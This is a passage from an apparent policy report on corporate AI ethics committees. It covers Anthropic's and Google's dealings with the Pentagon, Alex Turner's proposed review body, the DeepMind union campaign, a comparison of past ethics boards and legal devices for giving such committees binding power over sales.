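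In the earlier Calder example, a seller that insisted on a committee risked only the sale. A developer that sells to a government should also consider the risk of punishment. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the penalty was at least twenty times a year's income from the contract. A 5% chance of such a penalty would then cost, on average, at least as much as losing that year's income.

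Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate, and Lin issued her injunction within a month. The government pointed out that the company's revenue grew that spring. Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was protecting the company during that growth. A small developer with one large customer might not have survived the month, let alone paid for two lawsuits.

Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and she concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic. If that works, one company's refusal makes the next one less likely, the reverse of Glover's spiral. Still, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic. Their employers were less willing to take risks, since OpenAI had already accepted an any-lawful-use clause and Google did so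 in April.

It is hard to show that Anthropic's refusal changed what the military does. Officers were still using Claude in operations against Iran a day after the formal notice arrived, and the Pentagon soon had other models under looser terms. There is no public evidence that it has used those models for the two purposes Anthropic prohibited, so it is unclear whether the refusal prevented such uses or moved them to another supplier. Anthropic did at least avoid consenting to those uses. It also kept some leverage by building a model the government wanted, Mythos, which the National Security Agency was reportedly using by spring.

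### Whether a committee would have helped

An external committee might have reassured the Pentagon that Anthropic would not keep adding restrictions. The contract could have allowed only the committee to propose new restrictions, and only at renewal, so that officers could plan around the existing two. A committee might also have made the restrictions look less like one chief executive's politics.

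But many respected outsiders supported Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs on its side from former service secretaries, former national security officials, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. The majority in Washington accepted that the company meant well and ruled against it anyway. An ethics committee's opinion of Anthropic's motives would not have helped either, because the majority considered motives irrelevant.

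These supporters arrived after the break. If retired generals had helped draft the restrictions in 2024, they might have had more influence on the negotiations. But they probably could not have persuaded Hegseth, who objected to any private veto over the department, even one held by distinguished people.

A committee that reviewed uses during the contract would have looked much more like an operational veto than Anthropic's two clauses did. Michael complained about having to call the company for an exception, and with a committee he would have had to wait for a meeting. Calder's committee was effective because it could suspend the ministry's access. That power is close to what makes a supplier a risk under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act.

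The courts also disagree about what provoked the Pentagon, which affects whether a committee should speak publicly. If Lin is right that Anthropic's public criticism provoked it, a committee that publishes its findings or resigns in protest could expose the company to retaliation. A committee that advises in private would be safer, though weaker if it can only advise. If the D.C. Circuit is right that the refusal itself provoked the Pentagon, staying quiet would not have protected Anthropic, and a committee might as well speak openly.

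An ethics committee would be hardest to describe as a veto if it finished its work before the parties signed the contract. It would decide which uses to exclude, and the buyer could then accept or reject the terms. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions on roughly that basis until late 2025. After Hegseth's order of January 2026, no committee could have secured a limit stricter than the law unless he made an exception.

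Even then, outsiders could have helped Anthropic decide how much to concede. By late February Amodei had defended the restrictions in an essay, an interview and a public statement, so he could hardly accept a compromise without seeming to give in. People with no stake in the quarrel could have told him whether the last drafts guarded well enough against the two dangers. They would have had to work fast, because Hegseth's ultimatum gave Anthropic three days.

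## Google's Pentagon agreement and the review body its staff proposed

Google accepted the Pentagon's any-lawful-use clause in April 2026, two months after Anthropic had refused it. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract involving drone footage, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. Fortune (2026) reported that several employees resigned, Google decided not to renew the contract, and the company then became wary of defence work in general.

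### The principles of 2018 and their removal

After the protest, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The principles seem to have had some effect, because Google withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later that year.

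On February 4, 2025, Google removed both exclusions. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement but later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until June 2026, argues in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that the two statements cannot both be true.

Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighed the benefits of each project against its harms. But the old list was easier for employees to use. In 2018, an employee who heard about a weapons contract could compare it with a published rule. By 2025, she would have had to weigh the benefits and harms herself, probably without seeing the contract.

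### The classified agreement

The Information reported the agreement in the last week of April, hours after more than 560 Google employees published a letter against such work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The Jerusalem Post noted that Reuters could not verify the report, but GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* reports that Google said it had signed a deal for classified work. Neither side appears to have published the contract, so outsiders know its terms only from the press.

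The Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which cites The Information, the parties agreed that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". They also agreed that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

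Lawyers normally write "shall not" when they mean to prohibit something, so Google would probably have trouble proving that the Pentagon had breached a "should not". The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, the Pentagon could run a lawful programme of mass surveillance as long as somebody suitable supervised it.

Suppose Gemini picks targets and one officer approves forty of them an hour. Google might think ninety seconds per target is too short for "appropriate" oversight. The Pentagon could answer that the approvals were lawful operational decisions, and Google would have no right to stop them.

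Tom's Hardware reports that Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). An ethics committee at OpenAI could ask the company to tighten a filter during the contract. If a committee at Google had a filter tightened, the Pentagon could ask Google to loosen it again.

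### Google's defence of the deal

The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying the company was proud to join other AI and cloud companies in supporting national security. The spokesperson listed logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. Google also said it remained committed to a consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, who had announced Google's short-lived advisory council in 2019, also defended the contract.

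Few people would object to translation or fleet maintenance, and a company can reasonably want to help its own country's armed forces. But the any-lawful-use clause lets the Pentagon go beyond the uses on Google's list.

Google's better argument is that in February, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build swarms of voice-controlled drones. Its reviewers could therefore still turn down military work a year after Google dropped its weapons exclusion. But the contest was easier to review because it had a stated purpose. Under an agreement that allows any lawful use, reviewers judge the customer once, before anyone knows which lawful purposes the customer will choose.

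The spokesperson also stressed that Google was providing access through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. That sounds like hosted access, which a seller can monitor, but Turner guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's isolated network, where it would see no more than Anthropic could. He has no direct evidence, but it would be surprising if a classified network had an open connection to Google's ordinary data centres.

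### Turner's two red lines

Turner wanted Google to make the Pentagon a counteroffer. By his account, he wrote 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules in early 2026, and experts in military and surveillance law, whom he does not name, praised them. He has since published a generic version, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which refers to "The Company" throughout, so the text he gave Google may have differed in places.

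The first red line, on the use of force, requires an identifiable person to form an independent judgement about each target. A system fails this requirement if it produces recommendations faster than people can properly evaluate them, even if somebody approves every one. Automated defences against incoming missiles are exempt. The second red line forbids using bulk data to build profiles or risk scores of people unless investigators already suspect them on the basis of specific facts. Data that an agency buys from a commercial broker counts as bulk data, so the rule covers the gap in surveillance law that worried Amodei.

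Turner also tried to solve the problem of installed copies. Customers could use the AI for targeting or for analysing individuals only where the company could monitor and suspend the system. Customers with isolated networks would get narrow models for jobs such as translation, with licences that expire after twelve months. Researchers would first remove other abilities from these models so thoroughly that restoring them would not be worthwhile. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", the company would ask to see the legal memoranda behind the intended uses, and a neutral third party would check compliance.

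### The proposed Review Body

The proposed seven-member Review Body would have examined AI contracts with any agency that uses coercive power, including the Pentagon, foreign militaries, immigration agencies and local police. If a contract might cross either red line, the members would review it before it was signed, within ten business days or twenty at most. Most other contracts could start immediately, and the members would review them within fifteen business days. Any two members could reopen an active contract because of new information.

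The company's chief scientist would appoint the members and could remove them if he explained why in writing. At least four would come from AI research and two from the teams that sell to or work with governments. The seventh would be someone such as a lawyer or an ethicist. The rules don't require any member to come from outside the company, so the body would be an internal review by the definition used here. Turner proposed giving it more resources than most such groups have, including at least four full-time staff and a fifth of each member's working time.

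The members could pause a contract but not block it. Suppose a ministry wants a system that reads the phone records of a whole city and gives every resident a risk score. The Review Body finds that this breaks the rule on profiling and tells the chief scientist within two business days. He has two more to overrule the finding himself or pass it to the chief executive. If either of them wants the contract anyway, he can write an explanation and the company signs. (Another passage gives him thirty days for the explanation, which a hurried executive might take as permission to sign first.)

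If six of the seven members still disagreed, or five in a case about weapons, they could send the case to a committee of the board of directors, which would not have to act. But the two members from the government side would have to withdraw from cases about contracts their own teams had negotiated. If both withdrew from the phone records case, only five members would be left, one fewer than needed to send it to the board committee. Turner might not have minded much, since he had included the power to send cases to the board as something to trade away in negotiations.

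The Review Body's decision would have been binding on one subject, the company's safeguards. Its members would have had to approve any change that removed or weakened monitoring, misuse classifiers or the company's ability to suspend service. Google's promise to change filters at the government's request could well have conflicted with this requirement.

Turner's other safeguards relied on publicity inside the company. All AI staff would get a yearly report of how many findings executives had overruled. Anyone who wanted to abolish the Review Body or cut its budget would have to give those employees thirty days' notice and disclose the unresolved findings. That would have made the body much harder to close quietly than the DeepMind Health panel.

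The public would have learned little. A company lawyer would have attended every meeting so that the papers counted as confidential legal advice, and only the company could have waived that protection. Members would have had no right to publish the papers themselves. The papers might still have come out in a lawsuit, because American courts do not always accept that a lawyer's presence makes a document privileged.

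### How management handled the proposal

Turner's plan depended on Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In March 2026, while Google stayed silent, he publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner met him for lunch that month. Turner says in his newsletter, turntrout, that he proposed that Dean head the Review Body, but Dean did not champion the idea.

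In April Turner sent the document directly to Hassabis. Turner says Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it and some of their more junior colleagues looked at it, but the senior staff never gave Turner an answer. A few weeks later Google signed with the Pentagon. Turner learned of the deal at 11:45 p.m. from a group on the messaging app Signal, because Google had not announced it internally.

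Turner is the only source for this account of the lunch, the messages and the missing evaluation. He was disappointed by the outcome, but he reports details that do not help his case, such as Hassabis's willingness to have the proposal evaluated, and admits that the policy staff may have had legitimate reasons he did not know about. His claim that Dean could have stopped the deal is much weaker. He infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave, but Google might have refused to give in to such a threat.

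Dean left Google that summer, and no public information connects his departure to the contract. Turner had foreseen that Google might put a less sympathetic chief scientist in charge of the Review Body, so under the proposal the body's chair would have inherited Dean's powers over it. But the Pentagon would almost certainly have rejected Turner's terms after Hegseth's order of January 2026, a larger problem for which he had no remedy. Turner accepts this and says Google could then have walked away.

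### Petitions and resignations

Before the lunch, Turner had organised a petition asking Dean to oppose an unrestricted deal, and about 250 employees signed. More than 600 people eventually signed April's open letter to Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified AI work. Turner signed it too, although he would have allowed some classified uses.

Neither document appears to have changed the contract. The 2018 protest was several times larger, when Google was a much smaller company, and Google could satisfy it by giving up one contract. By April 2026, Google had watched the government punish Anthropic, and OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms. Google's leaders had more to fear from the Pentagon than in 2018, and less reason to think that refusing would deprive it of anything.

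The protests may have had some effect on the Pentagon. In March The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google, worried that it might back out again, because of the Maven episode and because Google employees had signed the brief for Anthropic. This gave Google's staff some influence, but it may have worked against them, since a buyer that expects staff to revolt has good reason to demand a contract that gives the seller no veto.

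Turner left in June. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, who worked on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. The BBC spoke to several workers about the military contracts, including others who had recently resigned from DeepMind, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

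One of the contracts that troubled Liguori was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement from 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbids the companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular parts of the government. Google has said the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military uses. If it turned out to be, an ethics committee could recommend suspending the services, but Google would have to breach the contract to do so.

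Liguori's public departure did have an effect. She disclosed that DeepMind's employment agreement had barred researchers from criticising the company for life, and DeepMind then began looking at how to change existing contracts, according to Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. The change would help any future ethics committee, because members who work for the company could then resign and explain why.

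### The union campaign in London

On May 5, 2026, two British unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's UK staff. They wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its old pledge on weapons and create an independent ethics body. As far as the press has reported, the unions have not said who would sit on that body, who would appoint its members or whether it could stop a sale.

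Only DeepMind workers who already belonged to the CWU took part in the vote, in which 98% backed unionising, as Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Workers in UK Launch Union Bid Over Military AI Deals* makes clear. Headlines wrongly attributed the figure to all of DeepMind's workers. A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage. The result shows how determined the union's members were, but it is little evidence of the views of the roughly 1,000 people the union wanted to represent.

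Google refused voluntary recognition on May 20 and offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters (2026), this opened a period of 20 working days under British rules, which both sides could extend, before the unions could seek recognition by law. The talks failed, and on November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot. A CWU official complained that Google's managers had treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith from the outset, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

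As of December 1, the organisers expected a ballot soon, but neither side had announced a date. According to Steinhorn, the ballot would cover 1,200 staff, and a simple majority of the votes cast would be enough for recognition. The organisers hope that more than half of the staff will vote. If exactly half did, 301 votes would be enough to win, which is about a quarter of the staff. Google could then fairly ask whether the other three quarters wanted an ethics body.

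Winning the ballot would not give the union a right to negotiate a review body. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), Google described the request it had refused as a request to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". It now argues that contracts and technologies fall outside the negotiations. British law largely supports that position. A union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure can make an employer bargain about pay, hours and holiday, but needs the employer's agreement to add other subjects.

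### Whether staff can supply the leverage

An advisory committee is weak because a company loses little by ignoring it. Employees who are hard to replace can change that. DeepMind's researchers are scarce, its managers worry about losing them, and Liguori points out that systems such as Gemini need constant maintenance. The CWU's organisers have considered research strikes. A strike could matter to the Pentagon as well as to Google, because a customer that wants new models soon after they appear depends on the people who train them.

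However, employees lack information. They could not organise against the final terms of the April agreement because they did not know them. A committee that sees draft contracts could tell staff when executives had overruled it, which would give them something specific to respond to while executives can still reverse the decision. Turner's proposal contains a modest version of this. An employee could ask whether the deployment she was working on complied with the red lines. If she learned that executives had overruled a finding against it, the company could not require her to continue.

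The union wants something similar, a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. It is more likely to win this right than to end the Pentagon contract. British law protects strikes only if they are mainly about employment matters, such as working conditions and the allocation of work. A strike over what an army does with Gemini might well fall outside that protection, but one over who must work on the army's system would be more likely to qualify. Google could respond by moving the work to willing staff in another country, so the right would affect the sale only if too few staff there were willing, or if enough of those who refused were essential.

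Turner thought Google would hardly notice if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but might give in to a few stars. But stars can negotiate privately, and a company can offer some of them a large bonus to stay. The others then cannot be sure that anyone will leave with them. A union is harder to break up this way. The people who care most also resign first, so the next protest starts with fewer supporters.

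Employees may also use their leverage against a committee, as they did with Google's outside council in 2019. They are more likely to defend a committee if they helped choose it, but a committee chosen by staff would give a government buyer one more reason to object. Employees could also lose this leverage. Some of the DeepMind employees told Steinhorn they want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

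## How the committees were constituted and what powers they had

Companies have tried seven quite different versions of the ethics body that DeepMind's unions want. The table compares them by the seven features described at the start, and adds the largest known change each body caused and what became of each body. "Unknown" means the public record doesn't settle the point.

| Body | Trigger | Mandate | Members and who chooses them | Who pays | Information | Freedom to publish | Power | Largest known change | Outcome |
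|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2014 board | Unknown; reportedly the creation of AGI | Oversight of AGI | Hassabis reportedly invited two; otherwise unknown | Unknown | A briefing; otherwise unknown | Discussions confidential | Reportedly binding over AGI; otherwise unknown | None known | One known meeting, in 2015; end unknown |
| DeepMind Health panel | Its own choice of topics; yearly report | DeepMind's health business | Outsiders; DeepMind had the final say | DeepMind | Full contracts, systems and staff, but not Alphabet's plans | Free; five days' notice from 2018 | Advisory | More patient involvement | DeepMind scrapped it when Streams moved to Google |
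| Google's 2019 council | Four planned meetings a year | Hard questions under Google's AI principles | Outsiders; Google | Nobody | Unknown | Google planned a summary; members' own freedom unknown | Advisory | None | Google closed it after nine days |
| Axon's board | Risky technology under consideration; product launches | AI products for police | Outsiders; Axon first, then members proposed others | Axon | Early plans; answers from engineers | Public products only | Advisory | Design of the number-plate camera | Nine members resigned in 2022; disbanded |
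| NSO's committee | Possible sales | Human rights risk of each customer | NSO officials and its investor's staff in 2021; who chose them unknown | Unknown | Staff's checks; records of use only if the customer gives access | Unknown | Could refuse a sale or add conditions | Over $300 million in rejected sales, by NSO's count | Current status unknown |
| Cellebrite's committee | Unknown | Principles to guide sales | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Advisory | None known | Cellebrite still cites it |
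| Microsoft's working group | A report from staff | Sensitive uses of AI | Employees; who chooses them unknown | Microsoft | Facts from a local colleague | Unknown | Could reject a use or add conditions; senior leaders decide the hardest cases | No face recognition at Californian traffic stops | Active |

### Details that matter in practice

Cellebrite's row is mostly blank, although the company calls its committee independent. The tasks Cellebrite announced for the committee include recommending principles to guide sales and reviewing what the company tells shareholders and the public about its policies. The committee could do both without looking at a particular buyer. Cellebrite's *Our Commitment to Corporate Responsibility* also describes an ethics advisory panel that would include human rights experts, police and former defence ministry staff. In January 2026, after a public relations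 firm had cited the committee as evidence of Cellebrite's commitment to human rights, Citizen Lab (2026) asked Cellebrite how the committee works and what checks the company had made before selling to Jordanian agencies.

According to NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021*, a board committee oversees the human rights programme, and a management committee considers possible sales. NSO reported that by 2023 the management committee consisted of the chief executive, the general counsel and the senior vice president for client business. So one of the three people who made sure the vetting worked also ran the division that dealt with customers.

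Short terms can weaken a committee that looks independent. Under its 2018 rules, the DeepMind Health panel's members were to serve one-year terms, usually for up to three years, so DeepMind could have declined to reappoint a critic after a single report. Axon's board was somewhat better protected because its existing members ratified new ones. It also had a source of information besides management, since employees could take ethical concerns to a board member who served as ombudsperson. The Axon AI Ethics Board's first report says she met with staff.

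A company can also avoid a trigger by describing its plans differently. Rick Smith described the school drone as only an idea, and he now calls the face recognition trial in Edmonton "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, according to the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. The trial may still affect the thousands of people on its watch list much as a launch would. Axon's *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition* says the company is proceeding with "insights" from the council that replaced the board, which does not mean that the council gave its approval.

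### Two cases without a working committee

Anthropic's use restrictions are not in the table because the company's executives chose and defended them without a committee. The restrictions lasted about two years, so a use restriction can survive without a committee as long as the buyer accepts it.

Alex Turner proposed a review body at Google with binding power over the company's safeguards, but Google never set it up. That is weak evidence about review bodies in general, because Google may have disliked Turner's red lines more than the idea of a committee.

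### Whether binding power explains the results

The case of Microsoft's working group best supports this explanation. The group rejected a police agency's plan to use face recognition at traffic stops, and the agency dropped the plan. Axon's board, which could only advise, voted against a police trial of the Taser drone, and within weeks Axon announced a drone for schools.

But Axon's board is also the worst fit, because it had no binding power yet led to more documented product changes than any of the other bodies. Axon also trained its employees on implicit bias at the board's suggestion. In a statement published by the Policing Project, the members who resigned credited the board with Axon's decision to set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. Advice was enough when Axon could follow it and still sell what it wanted, and the board needed a veto only for the drone.

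A veto over a sale also does little to control how an approved customer behaves later. NSO's committee could refuse buyers, but governments that had passed its checks hacked journalists. NSO says its contracts require customers to open their records when it investigates suspected misuse, so it usually gets to see those records only after someone has become suspicious.

### Whether timing explains them

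The best evidence that sellers should ask for an ethics board early comes from the sale of DeepMind. Its founders got a promise of a board while Facebook was still bidding, and they got nothing stronger after the sale. But the board was still ineffective.

Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 fits worst. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services about three years after the surveillance system started running. It could do this because it still ran the servers, which suggests that the date of the sale matters less than what the seller controls afterwards. (Microsoft acted after a law firm's inquiry, and there is no public evidence that its working group took part.)

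Axon's board wanted to hear about products before Axon began to design them. At first, Axon's presentations took up much of the meetings, and members learned about one product shortly before they were due to discuss it. Axon then began sending briefings and short videos in advance, which left more time for debate. This probably helped with ordinary products, but early notice of the police drone did not help the board stop Smith from announcing a different version.

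### Whether freedom to speak explains them

The resignations at Axon support this explanation best, because the members publicly explained why they resigned and the company paused the drone within days. Publicity had less effect later. In January 2023, nine former members released their full report on the police drone (Policing Project, 2023), but Smith was promoting drones at a company conference that same month.

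The DeepMind Health panel fits the pattern least well. Its members were freer to speak than those of any other body in the table, and their criticism had some effect. In 2017 they criticised DeepMind for doing too little to involve the public. A year later the company had an online group of more than 50 patients and carers and had held a day-long meeting with the public and health workers. The panel wrote that no other area of the company's work had changed so radically. It also publicly called for more separation from Alphabet, but Google still absorbed Streams.

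NSO and Microsoft also turned away business, although neither is known to have given its reviewers the right to speak in public. Reviewers have less need to go public if they can stop a sale.

### Whether the lack of other suppliers explains them

Face recognition on body cameras best supports this explanation. Axon's closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, told the Associated Press that it could add face recognition too but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively. A police force that wanted such cameras therefore could not get them by switching to Motorola, and Axon held back for six years.

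Fear of competitors is a poor explanation for Axon's decision to pursue the Taser drone. Axon dominates the market for stun weapons, so it had little reason to fear losing the business to a competitor if it followed its ethics board's advice. It overruled the board because its chief executive, Rick Smith, wanted the product.

Competition seems to affect what the buyer does after a refusal more than whether the seller refuses. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to turn to Amazon, and the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. In both cases, the buyer may have carried on much as before even though the first seller changed its own conduct.

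### The cost of following the advice

How much a company stood to lose by following the advice accounts for these cases better than any of the four explanations. Axon gave up little when it ruled out face matching, and DeepMind could easily change a button in its app. Both companies resisted when the advice threatened something they cared about much more, such as Smith's drone or Alphabet's control of a business it owned.

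Microsoft's partial withdrawal from Unit 8200 is less of an exception than it seems. It put a valuable relationship at risk, but The Guardian's reporting had already made keeping the unit as a customer risky too. Outside pressure can therefore make a company accept advice it would otherwise reject, and a committee may be most likely to succeed when staff, journalists or customers already want what it recommends.

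### Limits of the evidence

Seven bodies are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Even if each of the four had a yes-or-no answer, there would be sixteen possible combinations, and the cases cover only a few of them. None of the seven was an external committee with proven binding power over ordinary sales, which would most directly test the case for requiring one. The sample is also skewed towards committees that reporters noticed, often because they had failed.

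Much of the evidence comes from people with an interest in the result. Press coverage in 2026 still repeated NSO Group's total of more than $300 million in rejected sales, which the company had already given in June 2021. In that year's report, NSO also said that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the times customers had used Pegasus over three years. Most victims never find out, so the true rate of abuse could be much higher. Suppose customers used the software 20,000 times and 2,000 of those uses were abusive. If people discovered one abuse in 25, there would be 80 allegations, or 0.4% of all uses, when the true rate was 10%.

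Axon's former board members have an interest too. In their resignation statement, they cite the absence of face recognition from Axon's products as evidence of their influence, and later press reports say the board led Axon to abandon the technology. Neither the statement nor the reports mention that Axon had told the board it had nobody working on such a product.

Other successes may be unknown to the public. Axon's board wrote in its first report that its discussions appeared to have changed which products Axon developed, but non-disclosure agreements kept members from naming all the products they had discussed. The board's most important achievement could therefore involve a weapon that nobody outside the company has heard of. Some sales also end before a committee sees them. NSO had a list of more than 55 countries whose orders staff were not supposed to bring to the management committee,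 because of human rights, corruption and legal restrictions. Cellebrite has named seven places where it chose not to do business, including China, Russia and Venezuela, partly because of concerns about human rights and data security. Companies also publicise the refusals that make them look good, so the public record could understate or overstate the committees' success.

Nobody can observe what Axon would have done without its board, but Motorola offers a rough comparison. Motorola also held back from face recognition, though Axon's board did not advise it. That suggests public opposition and unreliable software might have kept Axon out of the market anyway. Smith's account is consistent with this. He says Axon continued its research in the laboratory after 2019 and began the trial once the technology had become "significantly more accurate", which a company without a board might also have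 done. But Motorola may have held back partly because Axon did. In that case the board influenced both companies, and comparing them would understate its effect.

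## Designs for a committee with binding power, and the legal alternatives

Lawyers could give an external committee binding power over sales by using legal devices already common in other deals. Each device needs someone who can go to court if the seller or the buyer ignores the committee, and a determined buyer can get around any of them.

### Conditions, licences and separate owners

The simplest device is a condition of closing, in which the seller and buyer agree that the buyer will pay and take over the company or system only after the committee approves in writing. Mergers often wait for a competition regulator in the same way, but the law requires that wait, whereas a seller and buyer who both want the deal can drop a condition they wrote themselves. The committee should therefore sign the contract too, so that nobody can change the condition without its consent and it can ask a court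 to stop the sale. A buyer who expects a refusal might still hire the company's researchers instead of buying the company.

A closing condition has no effect after the deal closes, but the seller can use it to make sure the committee is set up before then. DeepMind's founders, for example, could have refused to close until Google had appointed the ethics board's members and signed their charter.

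A licence that ends on breach lets the committee's rulings be enforced after the sale. The developer keeps ownership of the model, and the customer loses the right to use it if it ignores a ruling. The developer can then ask a court to stop the use, which is more useful than a claim for damages when the misuse has cost the developer no money. The developer's managers may prefer to keep the customer, so the contract should let the committee end the licence by itself. A customer with an installed copy can avoid enforcement by hiding how it uses the model. A government has other ways to keep using it. In the United States, a copyright owner can generally claim money when the federal government infringes the copyright, but cannot get an order to stop, and Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions.

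A licence also fails if the customer buys the developer, because the customer can then forgive its own breaches. The restrictions survive a purchase only if someone else owns the technology. Suppose Calder's founders give the code and the weights to a foundation, which lets Calder use them as long as it obeys the ethics committee. Whoever buys Calder gets its staff, its customers and a permission that the foundation can withdraw. The buyer can still have Calder's engineers train a new model to replace the foundation's. If models go out of date within a year, the foundation loses its leverage in about a year, unless the agreement also gives it Calder's future models. Few investors would pay much for a company on those terms. DeepMind's proposed nine-member board was a compromise of sorts, since Alphabet would have kept a third of the votes.

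### Paying and protecting the members

A committee also needs protection from a company that wants to cut its funding or change its membership. The trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back money it has paid in, and the trustees can keep paying the members however they rule. A company that dislikes the rulings can still wait for the money to run out. Meta's latest payment secures the board's work through 2028, according to Carozza, a co-chair of the board, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*.

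A permanent endowment would prevent this, but a larger committee would need a larger one. Schuett and colleagues put the Oversight Board's budget at $20 million a year. If a trust can safely spend 4% of its capital each year, it would need $500 million to cover that indefinitely, about three-quarters of the $650 million Google offered for DeepMind. The DeepMind Health panel cost far less. Its first-year spending plus the fees its nine members later received comes to about £115,000 a year, which an endowment of about £3 million could cover.

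Members are safer still if the company can remove them only for serious misconduct, because a member it dismisses for any other reason can sue. An article in Lawfare recommends removal protections for AI laboratories' internal safety bodies, modelled on those that independent American agencies have traditionally had. Long, staggered terms also help. If someone buys the company and gains the right to appoint its seven-member committee, one-year terms like those at DeepMind Health would let the buyer replace a majority within a year. With seven-year terms, one of which ends each year, this would take four years. If members choose their own successors, the buyer never gains a majority this way, but nobody outside can correct a committee that has lost touch. The easiest way for the buyer to avoid the committee's control is to abolish it, so the licence or the foundation's permission should lapse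 if the committee ceases to exist.

### Duties, members and votes

In the main study of how to design such a body, Schuett and colleagues suggest six possible duties: advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, supporting risk assessments, reviewing risk management, interpreting ethics principles and hearing from whistleblowers. None of these duties includes approving individual customers. The closest is advising the directors on matters such as military partnerships and mergers, so a developer that wants the committee to review its sales would have to add that duty. The developer should probably also let the committee hear from whistleblowers, because an engineer might tell an outsider what she would not tell her manager.

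A board that is a separate legal entity can serve several companies, which would spread the cost and build up expertise. If it blocked a sale to a ministry, the same members would also review the ministry's attempt to buy from another developer the board serves, an advantage Schuett and colleagues do not discuss. Competition law may limit this, because it restricts agreements among rivals to refuse a customer. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board, because it would limit their power.

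*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* suggests that a special formation committee should often choose the first members, since a bad choice can threaten the whole board, as Google found in 2019. Most of the boards examined in the paper had between 10 and 20 members. A smaller board can agree more easily, but one member's conflict of interest does more damage.

Voting rules can decide whether a sale goes ahead. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may be unable to act if it needs too large a majority or too many members present. Suppose Calder's committee needs five of its seven votes for any decision and splits four to three against the border ministry. If the contract requires the committee's approval, the ministry gets no access. If the contract grants access unless the committee objects, the sale goes ahead even though most members opposed it.

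How quickly a committee can meet also matters. According to the study, the Oversight Board's rules require eight weeks' notice for a meeting in person and two days' notice for a remote one, except in an emergency. A committee with the same rules would have had just enough time to meet before Hegseth's three-day ultimatum to Anthropic expired.

The members will also depend on the company for much of their information. Schuett and colleagues point out that the company may withhold the important part or hide it in a long document. They recommend that members check several sources against each other, including a few trusted employees.

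One suggested remedy for a company that disobeys the committee is a contractual penalty. A $1 million penalty would hardly deter a company from signing a $200 million contract, and a much larger one may be unenforceable, because courts in many countries reject penalties that are out of all proportion to the interest they protect. A court order delaying the sale would work better where the committee can get one.

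### Meta's Oversight Board as a model

Members of the Oversight Board urged AI developers for much of 2026 to set up similar bodies. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, agreed with Amodei that legislation is necessary but slow. They want independent bodies that rule on specific decisions, publish their reasons and draw their members from around the world. The company would have to follow the rulings and respond publicly to non-binding recommendations.

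They also want a standard that the company cannot change when it becomes inconvenient. The Oversight Board relies on international human rights law, and a committee on sales could do the same. It could then refuse a lawful use without appealing to its members' own politics, which would partly answer the complaint that nobody elected them. Human rights law is less helpful on questions such as how many targets an officer can properly approve in an hour.

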